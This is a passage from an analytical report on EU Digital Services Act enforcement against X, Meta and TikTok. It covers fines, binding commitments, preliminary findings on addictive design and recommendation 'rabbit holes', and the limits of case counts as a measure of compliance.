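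In an answer published in Officiële bekendmakingen, the official Dutch publications site, the government told parliament that the judges had interpreted existing EU rules and had not created a stricter national standard. Meta nonetheless made the change only for users in the Netherlands. Researchers could ask volunteers there and in Dutch-speaking Belgium, who read the same language but see different versions of the apps, which feed they use. If many more people in the Netherlands stay on the non-profiled feed, the old design probably kept others away from it.

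### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first non-compliance decision under the DSA and fined X €120 million. It found three breaches:

- **Verification badge:** X's blue tick had once shown that the company had checked who was behind an account. X then sold it to anyone who paid, without meaningful checks, which the Commission considered deceptive design.
- **Advertising repository:** entries lacked important details, such as the content of the advert and who had paid for it, and delays made the repository hard to use.
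- **Researcher access:** X's terms banned researchers from collecting public data independently, and its own procedure put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

X asked the General Court to annul the decision. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so X still had to submit a compliance plan. *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) announced approval of the plan on 16 July. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in July 2024. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan, so a researcher who struggled to get data in 2023 could wait more than three years for the remedy.

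Outsiders could see much of this. They could buy a badge or search for an advert they knew had run. Before the fine, X had refused to give data to Democracy Reporting International, which went to court. The decision didn't cover statements of reasons, but an Amsterdam court had already ruled that X broke its duty to provide them when it hid Danny Mekić's account.

In the same month, TikTok avoided a fine over its own advertising repository, which had been the subject of preliminary findings in May 2025. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reports that TikTok promised to show each advert as it appears in the feed, including its links, and to update the repository faster. A count of fines would therefore include only one of the two companies that received preliminary findings about their repositories. The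 difference may reflect each company's willingness to settle more than how bad its repository was.

### Meta's commitments on reports and complaints

On 24 October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard for users to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025)). It said the reporting process had unnecessary steps and a design that could confuse people and put them off. heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* adds that officials had "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms, and that people whose Facebook pages Meta had blocked found it very difficult to appeal.

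Hundreds of complaints can show how a procedure goes wrong but not how often, because the people who complain to Brussels are a tiny and unusually persistent group of Meta's users.

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made Meta's commitments on both procedures binding and gave the company four months to implement them. This should help users sooner than a decision that Meta would probably have challenged in court. But it also means the Commission won't decide whether the old procedures broke the law. EY's first audit had left that question, for Facebook's complaint system, to the Commission's investigation.

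The changes are due by the end of March 2027. Before Meta replaces the old screens, researchers who want to know whether the changes work need to record those screens, the number of steps and the share of people who finish a report.

### Preliminary findings on design

The Commission has issued several other preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. The table includes the two that have ended in commitments.

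| Preliminary findings | Company | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | TikTok | Advertising repository | Binding commitments |
| October 2025 | TikTok and Meta | Researchers' access to public data | Pending |
| October 2025 | Meta | Reporting content and challenging decisions | Binding commitments |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Pending |
| April 2026 | Meta | Keeping out children under 13 | Pending |
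| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design | Pending |
| July 2026 | TikTok | Safety of minors' accounts | Pending |
| November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the main feed | Pending |
| December 2026 | Meta | Scam adverts | Pending |

*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 10 July 2026) concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta didn't adequately assess how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large services to assess and reduce the systemic risks their design creates. The alleged breach differs from the one in Amsterdam because a platform could explain its feed perfectly and offer a lasting non-profiled option, yet still fail to assess how the default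 feed affects people who never switch.

In preliminary findings published on 6 November 2026, the European Commission said that the more a user interacts with a certain type of video, the more of it TikTok's "For You" feed recommends, and that this can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

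Officials described their method to journalists in more detail than usual. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that they obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts, but didn't need the exact algorithm. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the suspected harm comes from seeing hundreds of similar ones.

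The specific test methods were kept secret so that platforms couldn't game them. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the tests. TikTok can inspect and challenge the evidence, so its reply may be the most informative criticism, if that reply is ever made public.

TikTok's own risk assessment shows why officials wanted to run tests. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the 2025 report, in which TikTok acknowledged that repeatedly seeing similar videos may affect wellbeing. TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", or spacing out videos on themes that could become a problem in quantity. TikTok rated the risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, based partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges.

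Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so, as Isola points out, removal figures can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also gave a single rating to a whole group of risks, so readers can't tell how it rated this one. A useful measure would be the share of sessions in which a user sees more than a set number of similar videos in a row, with and without dispersion.

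The European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam adverts on 3 December 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* refers to millions of deceptive adverts and billions of impressions in the EU. Without the total number of adverts and impressions, these figures don't give a rate that can be compared with another platform's.

### Where officials and researchers tested the same thing

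Kaplan and colleagues found in an experiment that TikTok's "Not Interested" button works. Martin reports that the Commission thinks the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. Both may be right, because the experiment was too short to show whether the button's effect wears off by itself, and it didn't cover sadness or body image, the subjects that interested the Commission. A longer experiment on those subjects, in which some accounts press the button for a while and then only skip videos, would show whether the findings conflict.

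Bits of Freedom won a court case over the design of Meta's feeds using only phones and a browser. EY, which had access to the company, had passed the same design. Official findings on researcher access mostly confirmed what outsiders had reported. The organisations that track refused applications have a direct interest in the result, so it matters that a regulator with access to X's side of the story reached a similar view.

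### Why cases can't give a compliance rate

The number of decisions is not a reliable measure of how well platforms comply, because officials and claimants choose their cases. They choose services with many users, breaches they can prove, and subjects that worry politicians or the public. Much of the Commission's effort has gone into a few social media companies, though it has also opened cases against marketplaces such as AliExpress and Temu. Officials told Martin that other platforms also push users into rabbit holes, so the lack of a finding against those platforms doesn't mean that they comply.

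Suppose the Commission has investigated whether four of the 28 very large services complied with one duty, and found a breach at all four. The breach rate among all 28 could still be anything from 14% (4 of 28) to 100%, because nobody has examined the other 24. If officials instead drew ten services at random and found three in breach, their best estimate would be 30%. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from 3 to 16 of the 28, at 95% confidence. That range would still rule out a breach at nearly every service.

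Counting cases over time can also mislead. Three of the preliminary findings in the table date from 2025 and six from 2026. The Commission opened its main investigations of Meta and TikTok between February and May 2024, and these took about two years to produce most of their results, so the increase doesn't mean that the companies behaved worse in 2026. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts five preliminary findings against TikTok and notes that the company has so far faced no far-reaching consequences. The number of fines therefore reflects the Commission's speed and caution at least as much as TikTok's conduct.

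Private lawsuits add cases that the Commission hasn't taken up, but claimants, like the Commission, choose their cases. LexisNexis' *EU Digital Services Act litigation surges* (2026) describes growing numbers of private actions against Meta, TikTok, X and Amazon, with court rulings on non-profiled feeds coming ahead of public enforcement. Zenger told Jahangir that his group had to raise substantial funds quickly and would have risked paying both sides' lawyers if it had lost. Few groups will take that risk over a platform with a small market share or a breach that users can't see.

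Audits cover all very large services each year, so despite their weaknesses they are a better basis than fines for estimating how common breaches are. In the second round, many times more services received a negative overall opinion than the Commission had fined by then. The two figures measure different things, since one failed duty can be enough for a negative opinion. Still, the fines alone would have made breaches seem rare.

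Officials can check duties that appear on the screen without sampling. The Amsterdam judges checked seven screens for a visible switch and asked whether the user's choice lasted. A small team could do the same for every very large service with a recommender system, including those nobody has sued, and publish all the results on the same date.
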